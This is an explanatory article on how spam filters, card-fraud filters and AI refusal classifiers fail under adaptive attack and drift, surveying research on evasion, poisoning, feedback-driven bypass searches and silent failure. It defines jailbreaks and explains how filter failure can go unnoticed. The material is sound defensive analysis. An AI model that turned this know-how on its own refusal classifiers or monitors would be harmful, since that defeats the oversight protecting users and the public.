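# How content filters and refusal classifiers fail under adaptive attack, gradually or suddenly

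## What a content filter does and what counts as failure

A content filter is a program that examines items one at a time and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Email providers use filters to block spam, and shops and banks use them to block fraudulent card payments. Companies that offer AI models use filters called refusal classifiers. These block a request to the model, or the answer it is about to give, when the content looks dangerous, for instance because it concerns making a weapon. Nearly all of these filters are machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples how harmful and harmless items differ and sort new items on that basis.

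Some senders badly want their items to get through. A spammer whose messages stop arriving will write them differently, and a thief whose stolen card is declined at one shop will try another way of paying. A filter can therefore become less accurate even if its operator changes nothing. This can take months or less than a day, and in some cases the operator's own measurements barely change while it happens. Distinguishing these cases requires a few terms, mostly from statistics.

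### Scores, thresholds and the two ways to be wrong

A filter gives each item a score and blocks every item whose score is at or above a threshold that the operator sets. The email filter SpamBayes, for example, learns a spam score for each word from how often the word occurs in spam and in ordinary mail, then uses these to calculate a score for the whole message. As *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* (2020) explains, SpamBayes compares that score with two thresholds instead of one, so it can classify a message as spam, legitimate or unsure.

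The detection rate is the share of harmful items that the filter blocks; the harmful items it passes are misses. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. The two rates have different denominators, which matters a lot when harmful items are rare. Suppose 1,000,000 items arrive in a day and 1,000 of them are harmful. A filter with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 0.1% blocks 950 harmful items and 999 harmless ones. More than half of the items it blocks are harmless, even though both rates look excellent.

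The operator could lower the threshold to catch some of the 50 misses, but the filter would then block more harmless items too. If the false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to 1%, the filter would block 9,990 harmless items a day instead of 999, and would catch at most 50 more harmful ones. A higher threshold would anger fewer customers but miss more harmful items.

Whether a trade like that is worth making depends on the cost of each error. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com, describes one approach, which is to assign a cost to each outcome and take the action with the lowest expected cost. Suppose the score is a true probability p that the item is harmful, a false positive costs F, and a miss costs M. Blocking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F and passing has an expected cost of p × M, so blocking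 is better whenever p is above F / (F + M). The threshold should be 0.5 if the two errors cost the same and 0.01 if a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive.

Neither input is easy to get. Tax and colleagues say a firm can hardly put a price on damage to its reputation. They also warn that scores that behave like probabilities on one set of data may not do so on the latest data, because fraudsters change their methods and the amount of fraud can change quickly. A threshold that was right can therefore become wrong within a month, even if nobody changes it.

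To compare filters without choosing a threshold, researchers plot the detection rate against the false-positive rate at every threshold, which gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. The area under the curve, ROC-AUC, summarizes it in one number. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes ROC-AUC as a measure of how well a classifier distinguishes between classes. ROC-AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, counting ties as half. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for random guessing.

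ROC-AUC can be misleading for a busy filter because it gives every false-positive rate from 0 to 100% the same weight, while the filter in the example works at 0.1%. The range from 0 to 0.1% is a thousandth of the curve's width, so it can contribute at most 0.001 to the area. Two filters can therefore have ROC-AUCs less than 0.001 apart even if, at the threshold in use, one catches 95% of harmful items and the other 20%, provided the second filter's curve climbs steeply just past 0.1%. A high ROC-AUC means that a filter ranks items well overall, but it is rather weak evidence of the detection rate at the threshold in use.

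### Evasion, poisoning and attackers who adapt

Vassilev and colleagues divide attacks by the stage at which they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes an item so that a trained filter misclassifies it, while in a poisoning attack, the attacker corrupts the data from which the filter learns. The distinction is less clear when an operator keeps retraining a filter on live traffic, since an item sent today may be a training example next week.

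Poisoning and evasion tend to leave different traces. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defense Methods in the Cyber Security Domain* describes a poisoning attack on SpamBayes in which researchers got the filter to train on messages that raised the spam score of every word in a dictionary. A filter trained this way blocks ordinary mail, and people notice. Vassilev and colleagues say that such indiscriminate poisoning usually shows up in standard performance measures, though poisoning aimed at a few chosen items is much harder to defend against. Evasion adds misses, and a fraudster has no reason to report that a payment went through. *Security Theater* (2018) calls attacks on a finished classifier "exploratory" and rates them as more common and more dangerous than attacks on training, because they arrive among data that often has no labels.

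A bypass is a way of presenting harmful items so that the filter passes them. A bypass of an AI model's safeguards is usually called a jailbreak. A universal jailbreak is a single method that gets the model to answer most of the forbidden requests in a domain, rather than just one.

Simple changes can be enough to bypass a filter. Vassilev and colleagues report a case study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, which imitate real sites to steal passwords. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, researchers found 100 that attackers had altered to evade it. The attackers used crude methods such as cropping, masking or blurring an image. All 100 came from the uncertain samples, so the study doesn't show how many altered pages the detector passed with confidence.

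Whether an attacker responds to the filter matters more than how clever the attacker is. A static attack uses a fixed set of harmful items prepared beforehand, while an adaptive attack changes in response to the particular filter it faces. Adapting requires feedback, but surprisingly little. Even attackers who know nothing about a classifier's internals, and can only submit items and see the outcome, typically need fewer than 1,000 queries with recent techniques, according to Vassilev and colleagues. A filter that handles a million items a day receives that many in about a minute and a half. The figure applies only when every query gets an answer, so a payment processor that freezes a card after three odd purchases is harder to attack than a laboratory model.

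Tests with static attacks have been poor predictors of what adaptive attackers can do. The same taxonomy reports that Carlini and Wagner got past ten methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and that Tramèr and colleagues later circumvented thirteen published defences with attacks designed for the purpose. A detection rate is measured against a particular set of attacks, so it is of little use to a reader who doesn't know which attacks were used and whether anyone adapted them to the filter.

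### Drift, and how fast counts as sudden

A filter can go out of date with or without attackers, and the general name for this problem is concept drift. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) defines a concept as the joint probability distribution P(X, Y), where X is the features of an item and Y is its label, here harmful or harmless. Drift has occurred between times t and u if P_t(X, Y) differs from P_u(X, Y).

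Such a change can affect P(X), the mix of items that arrive, as a Christmas rush does. It can also affect P(Y | X), the probability that an item with given features is harmful, as when criminals start making a type of purchase that used to be innocent. Webb and colleagues give a similar example of what they call subconcept drift: a new form of fraud changes the probabilities only for transactions that resemble it, while other fraud may continue as before. The filter still catches the old fraud, which makes the new misses easier to overlook.

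Tax and colleagues also sort drift by cause. Attackers cause adversarial drift in order to beat the filter. Natural drift has outside causes, such as the seasons, the Covid-19 pandemic or a redesign of the website. A third source is updates to other filters upstream. For example, a better check at login changes which fraudsters reach the payment page. The cause also affects the speed of drift. Changes to a website often cause sudden drift, because new code takes effect all at once. Fraudsters tend to cause gradual drift, because they do more of what works and less of what fails, and they sometimes go back to an old method to see whether the filter still catches it. Tax and colleagues are practitioners generalising about online commerce, and they concede that little is known about how fraudsters respond to being blocked. It would be rash to extend their generalisation to someone who wants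 one dangerous answer from an AI model and isn't running many attacks to shift effort between.

*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) defines a drift's width as the distance between its starting point and its end point, and a sudden, or abrupt, drift has a width of zero. This definition works for artificial data, where the experimenter decides when the change happens. The operator of a real filter never observes a width of zero because, as *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) notes, we observe drift only indirectly, through the samples that fall within some window.

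More practically, Webb and colleagues count a drift as abrupt if it is complete within a maximum duration δ and as extended if it takes longer, and they let δ vary from one data stream to another. Žliobaitė (2010) similarly notes in *Learning under Concept Drift* that the speed and severity of a change are relative to the length of the stretch of data being examined.

For a filter, the sensible value of δ is the review period, the interval at which the operator looks at the results. Degradation is then abrupt if the detection rate falls from its old level to its new one within a single review period, and gradual if the fall spreads over many. Suppose the rate drops steadily from 95% to 20% in 24 hours. An operator who checks every hour sees it fall about three points each time, while one who checks every Monday sees 95% and then 20%. A fall of the same size over ten weeks is gradual for the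 Monday operator, at 7.5 points a week, but abrupt for a firm that relies on a yearly audit. Whether a failure is sudden therefore depends partly on the review period, which the operator can change.

The definition leaves open how large a fall must be to count as a failure. Webb and colleagues rightly measure magnitude separately from duration, since a drop from 95% to 93% within an hour is abrupt but would worry few operators.

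A filter's detection rate can fall gradually even if a bypass works completely from the first day, because its use can spread gradually. In what Webb and colleagues call probabilistic drift, an old and a new concept exist side by side and the new one takes a growing share. Suppose a fraction f of harmful items uses a bypass that the filter never catches, while the filter still blocks 95% of the rest. The detection rate is then 0.95 × (1 − f), which is 85.5% when 10% of harmful items use the bypass and about 20% when 79% do. Žliobaitė observes that the new items are easy to mistake for random noise at the start of such a drift.

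### A failing filter can look like a quiet day

If the detection rate on the same million items falls from 95% to 20%, the filter misses 800 harmful items instead of 50. It now blocks 200 harmful items and, as before, 999 harmless ones, so the daily total of blocked items falls from about 1,949 to about 1,199. The operator has no count of misses and sees only that the filter blocked 750 fewer items than usual, which could also mean that fewer harmful items arrived.

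| | Ordinary day | Failing filter | Quiet day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful items that arrive | 1,000 | 1,000 | 210 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 20% | 95% |
| Harmful items blocked | 950 | 200 | 199 |
| Harmless items blocked | 999 | 999 | 1,000 |
| Total blocked | 1,949 | 1,199 | 1,199 |
| Misses | 50 | 800 | 11 |

The counts of blocked items in the last two columns differ by at most one. An employee who opened every blocked item would find that about one in six was harmful on either day. Complaints from wrongly blocked users would also stay level. Overall accuracy, the share of all items that the filter gets right, falls from 99.90% on the ordinary day to 99.82% with the failing filter, a difference most people would attribute to rounding. The 800 misses are among the nearly 999,000 items that the filter passed, which nobody has a routine reason to check.

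When harm is rarer, even the drop in the total becomes hard to detect. If only 100 of the million items are harmful, the filter blocks about 1,095 items when it works and about 1,020 when it has failed. If the filter's errors are independent, chance alone makes the total vary with a standard deviation of about 32. A drop of 75 would then be unusual, but it wouldn't prove that the filter had failed. Real traffic also varies more than this, and a day with 7.5% fewer ordinary items would produce the same drop even if the filter were working normally.

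This is silent failure, in which the detection rate falls while the filter's ordinary operating figures still look normal. Reliable labels showing which of the passed items were harmful would expose it. Tax and colleagues note that until labels come in, a change in P(Y | X) is detectable only if P(X) changes too. That helps little here, because harmful items make up a thousandth of the traffic in the first version of the example. Even if every attacker switched methods overnight, 99.9% of the items would look the same as before.

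Labels also tend to come late. Label delay is the time between a filter's decision and finding out whether it was correct. For online fraud, Tax and colleagues put it at minutes to days when an investigator examines the case, and at days to weeks when the label comes from outside, such as from the bank that issued the card. Some labels never come, since a person who has coaxed a dangerous answer out of an AI model is unlikely to report it. If labels take three weeks and the detection rate collapses over ten days, the collapse is over before its first label arrives, and the weekly reviews until then still show 95%.

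## Email spam filters, 2003 to 2008

Most spam filters of the early 2000s used naive Bayes, a method that treats each word in a message as separate evidence and adds it all up. The method was simple and fast, and worked well until spammers learned to exploit how it combined the evidence. Researchers then measured in the laboratory how much worse such filters could perform under attack. Others studied years of archived spam, which gives a better idea of how quickly spammers changed their methods in practice.

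### How a naive Bayes filter adds up words

The filter learns by counting. From a collection of labelled mail it estimates how often each word occurs in spam and how often it occurs in legitimate messages. For a new message containing the words x₁ to xₙ, it calculates the log-odds that the message is spam:

log [P(spam | x) / P(legit | x)] = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ | spam) / P(xᵢ | legit)]

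The first term on the right reflects how common spam is in general. Each term in the sum is one word's contribution, which is positive if the word is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. The total is the message's score.

Here is a small invented example, with logarithms to base 2 to keep the numbers whole:

| Word | Share of spam containing it | Share of legitimate mail containing it | Contribution |
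|---|---|---|---|
| prize | 8% | 1% | +3 |
| claim | 8% | 2% | +2 |
| meeting | 1% | 8% | −3 |

Suppose half of all mail is spam, so that the first term is zero, and the threshold is 4, or odds of 16 to 1 that a message is spam. A message with the words "prize" and "claim" scores 5, and the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds the word "meeting", the score drops to 2 and the message gets through. By the filter's estimate, the message is still four times as likely to be spam as not, but the operator set a high threshold to avoid blocking legitimate mail.

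The method is called "naive" because it assumes that words occur independently of one another within spam and within legitimate mail. The sum therefore doesn't reflect whether "meeting" is related to the rest of the message. A human reader would skip the stray word and still see the prize offer, so the spammer keeps the whole sales pitch and only has to make the message longer.

### The game between filter and spammer

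In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled the contest between spammers and filters as a game with costs on both sides. They argued that ordinary methods for handling concept drift weren't enough, because those methods allow for data that changes over time but not in response to the filter. Later theorists developed the game approach under the name strategic classification.

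In the model, the filter's operator gains from correct verdicts, loses from wrong ones and may have to pay to measure some features of a message. The spammer gains when spam gets through and pays a cost Wᵢ to change feature i, such as the price of sending a longer message or the sales lost because a reworded pitch is less persuasive.

When a spam message scores above the threshold, the spammer looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the log-odds enough to get it through, and makes them only if they cost less than a delivered message is worth. In the invented example, the message was 1 above the threshold, and "meeting" lowered the log-odds by 3. Finding the cheapest set is in general as hard as the knapsack problem, which involves choosing among items of different sizes and values, but Dalvi and colleagues made the calculation manageable by rounding the log-odds. It took less than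 5 milliseconds per email when the spammer could only add words.

The operator can respond with a filter that works backwards from each message x′ that arrives, adding up the probabilities of all the original spam messages that a rational spammer would have turned into x′. This makes some innocent-looking messages suspicious because they score just below the threshold. Altered spam tends to end up there, since a spammer who wants to add as few words as possible stops as soon as the message passes.

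Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. A delivered spam message was worth 20 units to the spammer, and each added word or replaced word cost 1. In another version, the spammer paid by the character and could afford 200 of them. These are the results when a false positive cost the operator ten times as much as a miss:

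| What the spammer does | Misses by the ordinary filter, out of 481 | Misses by the improved filter, out of 481 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not reported |
| Adds up to 20 words | 481 | 93 |
| Adds up to 200 characters' worth of words | 477 | 94 |
| Replaces up to 20 words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Adding twenty words to spam messages reduced the ordinary filter's detection rate from 80% to zero. The filter blocked 2 legitimate messages, as it had before. An operator would have found this failure hard to miss, because spam made up a sixth of the mail and the total number of blocked messages fell from 389 to 2.

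The improved filter recovered everything it had lost when spammers added words, but it still missed a third of the spam when they used synonyms. Even this recovery depended on the generous assumptions that each side knew the other's costs and that the spammer knew the filter perfectly but didn't expect the operator to respond.

Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds, and the filter's performance alternated between two levels without settling. When the spammer used innocent words heavily, the filter began to treat them as signs of spam. The spammer then dropped them, and the filter went back to treating them as innocent. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a simplified version of the game, in which each alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, always has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies where neither side can do better by changing only its own. But finding it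 requires the exact probability of every possible message, which neither side has.

### Good words and the value of feedback

Real spammers don't have a copy of the filter's word list. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek measured how much this protects the filter. They used mail that volunteers at Hotmail, Microsoft's email service, had labelled as spam or legitimate. They trained on 500,000 messages from before 1 May 2004 and tested on 10,000 from the following week, sent to different users.

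Lowd and Meek compared a naive Bayes filter with a maximum entropy filter. Both add up word weights, but the maximum entropy filter learns its weights jointly, choosing those that best separate spam from legitimate mail. Both filters had a false-positive rate of 10%, which is very high for real use, although Lowd and Meek attributed some of it to volunteers mislabelling messages. At that rate, the maximum entropy filter missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes, so most operators would have preferred it.

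In a passive attack, the spammer guesses which words are innocent and gets no feedback. Adding random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, probably because so many spammers had already tried them. Words that are common in English helped a little, but it usually took about a thousand or more to get half of the blocked spam through. Words that are common in ordinary English but rare in spam worked much better, and in the best case 112 of them got half of the blocked spam past a naive Bayes filter.

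In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which ones arrive. Lowd and Meek tried a quick search for innocent words and a thorough one for the most effective words. The table shows how many words had to be added to get half of the blocked spam through, with the number of test messages in brackets.

| Attack | Naive Bayes | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Passive, best result | 112 (0) | 149 (0) |
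| Active, quick search | 59 (3,083) | 20 (4,262) |
| Active, thorough search | 29 (61,982) | 9 (68,987) |

The filter that was more accurate on ordinary mail was much weaker than naive Bayes against a spammer with feedback because of how it weighted words. The word it weighted most heavily as a sign of legitimate mail could by itself supply 63% of the score reduction needed to get the median blocked message through, compared with 13% for naive Bayes. A spammer with feedback could search for such words, which one without feedback was unlikely to find. Testing the filter on a fixed collection of old spam would not have revealed this weakness to the operator.

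The search is more worthwhile when the filter protects more mail. Lowd and Meek thought sending 100,000 test messages would be reasonable to get 10 million emails past a filter, but even 10,000 might be too many if the filter protected only 1,000 accounts. Large providers are therefore more attractive targets, but they also see more of the attack and can learn from it sooner.

Lowd and Meek found only one effective defence, which was to retrain the filter on mail that included the attack messages. In their trial, the spammer had a list of 1,000 innocent words and added up to 100 of them to each message, stopping once the message passed the filter. The amount of spam that naive Bayes blocked fell by 63% when the words came from a quick search and by 87% when they came from a thorough one. The amount that maximum entropy blocked fell by more than 99% in both cases. After retraining on 5,000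 recent messages, including the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had before the attack.

This is encouraging, but the retrained filters were tested on the kind of word list they had just been trained on. A spammer could search for a new list. Lowd and Meek wrote that they "assume (and hope!)" that operators can retrain filters faster than spammers can find new lists.

The trial measured how much detection fell but not how quickly. Once a spammer completes a word list, their mail can go abruptly from mostly blocked to mostly delivered with the next mailing. The provider's overall detection rate falls only as fast as such lists spread among spammers, which laboratory tests can't measure.

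### Poisoning a filter through its own retraining

Spammers can also attack a filter through its retraining, because some of the new training data comes from them. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes two early tests in which common words in the training spam reduced a filter's precision, the share of blocked messages that really are spam. Precision fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in the other. In the first test, legitimate mail's share of blocked messages roughly doubled, from 16% to 33%.

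The dictionary attack on SpamBayes, mentioned earlier as an example of poisoning, comes from a 2008 paper by Nelson, Barreno and colleagues at Berkeley. *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* assumes that an organisation retrains its filter regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail it receives. The attacker can write the body of a message but can't choose its label, and every attack message enters the training data correctly labelled as spam.

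SpamBayes gives each word a raw score of s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam that contains the word and h is the share of legitimate mail that contains it. In an invented example with 5,000 messages of each kind, a word that occurs in 20 legitimate messages and no spam scores 0, the strongest possible evidence that a message is legitimate. If an attacker adds 101 spam messages that all contain the word, s rises to about 2% while h stays at 0.4%, and the score jumps to about 0.83. The word now counts as evidence of spam, as does every other word of this kind in the attack messages.

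Nelson and colleagues tested this attack on a training set of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection based on the emails of the energy company Enron. An attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages and used 90,000 common words from internet discussion groups made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail. They judged that most users would then be better off without the filter, so an attacker could get spam through by making users switch it off.

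The figure of 1% understates the attacker's effort, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because attack messages that contain most of a dictionary are very long. When attack messages made up 2% of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as the original training set. An operator who checked the size of incoming messages might well notice them.

They also described a focused attack, which tries to make the filter block one particular legitimate message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words likely to appear in the bid. In a test with 20 target messages, guessing 30% of the words in each target changed the filter's classification of 60% of the messages.

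Both attacks are abrupt in the sense defined earlier, because the poisoned messages do nothing until the operator retrains the filter, and a single update then causes all the damage. Users soon notice the dictionary attack, but the focused attack is harder to notice because it removes one message that the recipient may not have been expecting and hardly changes the filter's overall figures.

Nelson and colleagues tested two defences against poisoned training mail, and both had gaps. The first checks each new message before training on it, by comparing small filters trained with and without it. It identified every dictionary attack message and wrongly flagged none of 120 ordinary spam messages, but it couldn't tell focused attack messages from other spam, because they do no harm until the targeted email arrives. The second resets the filter's thresholds after each retraining. With this defence,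 SpamBayes stopped classifying legitimate mail as spam, but it labelled almost all the spam "unsure", even when the attacker controlled only 1% of the training mail.

### Which tricks died out

Archived spam can show how quickly real spammers changed their methods. Most research on it relies on SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with hundreds of handwritten rules. Many of the rules detect a particular trick, such as a misspelt drug name or a forged date. Counting the messages that match such a rule each month gives a rough history of the trick.

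In 2006, Calton Pu and Steve Webb used 495 SpamAssassin tests to track spammers' use of different tricks over time. Irwin and Friedman repeated the study two years later. Their paper, *Spam Construction Trends*, reports that 236 of Pu and Webb's tests (48%) showed extinction, meaning that use of the trick fell to zero or nearly zero. Another 64 (13%) showed co-existence, in which spammers kept using a trick although filters could detect it. The other 195 (39%) fluctuated too much to fit either pattern.

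Irwin and Friedman applied a newer version of SpamAssassin to 169,274 spam messages from 2003 to 2007 and classified 51% of its tests as extinct, 31% as co-existent and 18% as complex. Their extinction figure is similar to Pu and Webb's but falls short of confirming it. Pu and Webb hadn't published their method for sorting the tests, so Irwin and Friedman devised their own, which counts a trick as extinct even if it hardly ever appeared in the collection.

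In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues recorded when SpamAssassin began to detect each spamming trick. They ran six releases of the filter, from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million spam messages that had arrived at trap addresses between 1998 and 2010. Some tricks nearly vanished after a rule appeared. Invalid message identifiers that imitated Microsoft Outlook fell from 23% of spam to 1%, and subject lines entirely in capitals fell from 13% to 1%. Others became more common. Illegal characters in the subject line rose from 1% to 5%, and greetings in which the sending computer gave a name containing what looked like a numerical internet address rose from 2% to 9%.

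The tricks that vanished were mostly easy to give up, since a spammer can turn off capitals in a minute. A numerical greeting probably reflects the hijacked home computers that spammers used to send mail, and replacing those takes more work. This is an interpretation of the figures, but it fits the model of Dalvi and colleagues, in which a spammer changes a feature only when the benefit outweighs the effort.

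It is also hard to show that the filters caused the extinctions, because developers write rules for tricks that are popular at the time, and some of those would have gone out of fashion anyway. One example is hiding words with HTML, the code that formats web pages and many emails. Pu and Webb attributed the decline of this trick to filters, and Guerra and colleagues see the arrival of SpamAssassin's rule against it in 2004 as support. But Guerra and colleagues also report that the decline began at the end of 2003, so this rule can't have started it, though other filters may have.

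Some rules lasted surprisingly well even though spammers could read them. *The Life of a SpamAssassin Rule* (2005) follows a rule that recognised a particular format of the marker separating the parts of an email. It matched 17.5% of a large spam collection from January 2004 to May 2005 and no legitimate messages. The developer who wrote the post chose this rule to show that a published rule can stay useful for a long time, so it isn't evidence of how long rules usually lasted.

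The archives suggest that filters mostly failed gradually in these years, because spammers didn't all change at once. In 2010, the filter's 2009 release matched more rules than any other release on 60% of spam, but the 2007 release still matched the most on more than 15%. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers kept using old mailing software, or still believed the old tricks worked.

The archive also contained a large group of messages, 36% of the total, that became the most common kind of spam around 2004. Using its content rules alone, the June 2004 release caught 2% of this group, while the January 2007 release caught practically all of it. An operator who installed the 2004 release and never updated it would have missed nearly all of these messages from the start. The filter's overall detection rate would have fallen as they made up more of the traffic, much as in the earlier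 calculation with a growing share f of items that use a bypass.

### Image spam in 2006 and 2007

Spammers also responded to word-counting filters with image spam. They put the sales pitch in a picture and surrounded it with harmless text, so the filter had only harmless words to count. When providers began comparing pictures with known spam images, spammers varied each copy slightly.

The security company Kaspersky, in its review of 2006, named the use of graphics as a distinguishing feature of that year's spam. But *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*, by Wang, Irani and Pu, examined 5.1 million messages from the Spam Archive, the best-known public archive of spam, and found that image attachments stayed below 5% of spam in every period from 1998 to 2013. This figure excludes images that a message loads from the web. It also doesn't show how steeply image spam rose or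 fell, or therefore whether filters failed against it gradually or suddenly.

Wang and colleagues report that in 2006 one of the archive's trap addresses received a large and growing amount of spam, most of it duplicates, and that the archive's owner then disabled the address. Much of the archive's 2006 data may therefore come from whichever spammers had found that address.

This also casts doubt on what looks like the clearest abrupt change in Guerra and colleagues' data. SpamAssassin's January 2007 release matched more rules than any other release on over 65% of spam from 2006, but on less than 30% of spam from 2007. Guerra and colleagues infer that spammers quickly abandoned their 2006 methods once the new release could detect them. Spammers may well have done so, but losing a spam trap full of near-identical messages could produce a similar drop. Even if the inference is right, yearly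 figures can't show whether the change took a week or ten months.

### Mail filters today and spam rewritten by language models

Mail services in 2026 check where a message comes from as well as what it says, using blacklists of known spam sources and cryptographic signatures that tie a message to the domain that sent it. Both methods were in use by 2007. A spammer who rewrites a message still has to send it from somewhere, so the laboratory miss rates of 2004 don't apply to a large provider today.

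Language models can cheaply rephrase an entire spam pitch. The closest early experiment is the synonym test, in which a spammer restricted to swapping single words got 408 of 481 messages past an ordinary naive Bayes filter. A filter that looked only at words would probably do no better against a fully rephrased pitch. It is unclear how much worse a modern filter would do, because the early studies didn't test text of this kind or filters that combine text with evidence about the sender.

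Using a language model to rewrite spam fluently is still a passive attack if the spammer gets no feedback, and it could backfire, as adding random dictionary words did at Hotmail. If many spammers used the same model, the phrases it produces most often would become common in spam, and a retrained filter would count them against a message. But a phrase's effect on the spam score depends on the ratio of its frequency in spam to its frequency in legitimate mail. People also use language models to write legitimate email, and the more they do, the closer that ratio gets to 1 and the less useful the phrases are for detecting spam.

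## Payment fraud filters and late labels

People who receive spam usually recognise it at once, and most email programs have a button for reporting it. The cardholder is the person best placed to recognise a fraudulent card payment, but may not read a statement for weeks. Until then, the bank has no record that its filter missed anything. Researchers with access to real card data have estimated the harm from this delay and designed filters that partly make up for it.

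### How a bank learns that a payment was fraudulent

In *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2017), Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues describe a system modelled on one that their industrial partner used every day. A payment request first goes through security checks, such as whether the card has enough money, and a few simple rules that deny obvious fraud. These have to be very fast. The bank authorises payments that pass, and a classifier then scores them using further information, such as the cardholder's usual spending. The highest-scoring payments trigger alerts. Investigators phone the cardholders and block the card if the payment was fraudulent. A correct alert therefore comes too late to stop the payment that triggered it, but blocking the card prevents further fraud.

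Investigators have time for only a few alerts. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) uses data on payments by European cardholders between September 2013 and January 2014. They made about 160,000 payments a day, and about 304 a day were fraudulent. The researchers assumed that investigators could check 100 alerts a day. Even if every alert were correct, two thirds of the fraudulent payments would go unflagged. But investigators also check a card's other recent payments, so one alert can uncover several frauds.

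Most other labels depend on cardholders disputing payments, which can lead to a chargeback, where the bank takes the money back from the shop. These labels can arrive late because some people check their statements less often than others and a dispute involves paperwork. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues give one month as an example of the delay. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, the system labels it genuine by default. A fraud that both the filter and the cardholder miss therefore enters the training data as genuine, so the filter learns to pass similar payments.

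Tax and colleagues point out that when an online shop automatically blocks a payment, no chargeback can follow, so the shop never gets proof that the payment was fraudulent. The shop therefore never learns how many frauds it blocked, and it learns how many it missed only when the chargebacks arrive. It needs both numbers to calculate a detection rate. Some firms approve a fixed percentage of payments whatever their score, as a control group. This gives them unbiased labels, but they have to let some fraud through, and they still have to wait for the chargebacks.

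### Separate models for fast and slow labels

A bank has two kinds of fraud label. Investigators label about a hundred recent payments a day, all of which already looked suspicious. The rest get their labels later, based on whether customers dispute them. The simplest approach is to train one model on all the labels, but the investigators' labels are then too small a share of the training data to have much influence.

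Dal Pozzolo and colleagues instead trained one model on the investigators' labels (F) and another on the delayed ones (D), and averaged the two probabilities:

P(fraud | x) = ½ P_F(fraud | x) + ½ P_D(fraud | x)

The researchers assumed that all delayed labels arrived after seven days. The models were random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. The table shows the average share of the 100 daily alerts that were fraudulent.

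| Training method | 2013 data | 2014 data |
|---|---|---|
| Investigators' labels only | 61% | 60% |
| Delayed labels only | 54% | 55% |
| One model trained on both | 56% | 56% |
| Two models, averaged | 70% | 66% |

There were 304 frauds a day, so 70 correct alerts covered 23% of them and 56 covered about 18%. Both shares are low, mainly because there were so few investigators, but the improvement from 56 to 70 required no extra staff or labels.

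The 2017 study repeated the test on more data, over 75 million payments in total, and counted fraudulent cards instead of fraudulent payments. In the ten months of data from 2014 and 2015, averaging two models found 37 fraudulent cards in every 100 checked, compared with 25 for a single model trained on both kinds of label.

The study also comes close to measuring the effect of late labels directly. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained one model on all payments from the latest seven days, as if investigators could label every payment immediately. They trained another on eight days of payments whose labels came a week late. The first found 30 fraudulent cards per 100 checked in the 2014–2015 data, and the second found 25. In the 2013 data, the figures were 25 and 21. A one-week delay therefore reduced the number of fraudulent cards found by about a sixth, and a week is optimistic if disputes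 can take a month. The researchers also tried a 15-day delay, and the averaged models did slightly better than before. But they had also doubled the number of days of investigators' labels, so this test can't isolate the effect of the longer delay.

Surprisingly, the averaged models also beat the model with immediate labels for everything, by 37 cards to 30. Investigators only see the riskiest payments, and a model trained on suspicious payments is better at ranking those. The model with immediate labels had a higher ROC-AUC, 0.96 compared with 0.94, because it was better at ranking the many ordinary payments that investigators would never see. Choosing between the models by ROC-AUC would therefore have led an operator to pick the one that caught less fraud.

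Equal weights were close to the best choice. The researchers calculated in hindsight which weight would have worked best each day, and the average was 0.52. A follow-up, *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018), kept the two-part design and called the investigators' labels very important for dealing with concept drift.

The design helps less against a completely new kind of fraud than these results suggest. There are so many payments and only 100 alerts, so a payment needs a combined score close to 1, which requires a high score from both models. If the model trained on recent labels gives a payment 0.9 and the other gives it 0.3, the average is 0.6, which is probably too low for an alert. If both models give a new fraud a low score, no investigator sees it and it produces no fast label.

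Dal Pozzolo and colleagues tried to correct for this selection by giving more weight to investigated payments that had been less likely to be selected. The results got worse, because the method reduced the influence of the payments most likely to be fraudulent. Another option is to ask investigators to check some low-scoring payments, but the researchers thought investigators would ignore such requests, since each check takes time away from a riskier card.

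### How quickly card fraud changed

The 2017 study included a model that the researchers trained once and never updated. With a 15-day label delay, it found 23 fraudulent cards per 100 checked in the 2014–2015 data, and a model retrained every day on the delayed labels found 24. In the 2013 data, the figures were 20 and 24. (The paper's discussion says that the model without updates did better, which is presumably a slip, since its averages were lower.)

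Ten months without an update did surprisingly little harm, at least compared with retraining on old labels. This fits the view of Tax and colleagues that fraudsters mostly cause gradual drift. The evidence is fairly weak, however, because the figures cover only the cards that investigators checked. A new kind of fraud that got past both models would hardly have changed these figures.

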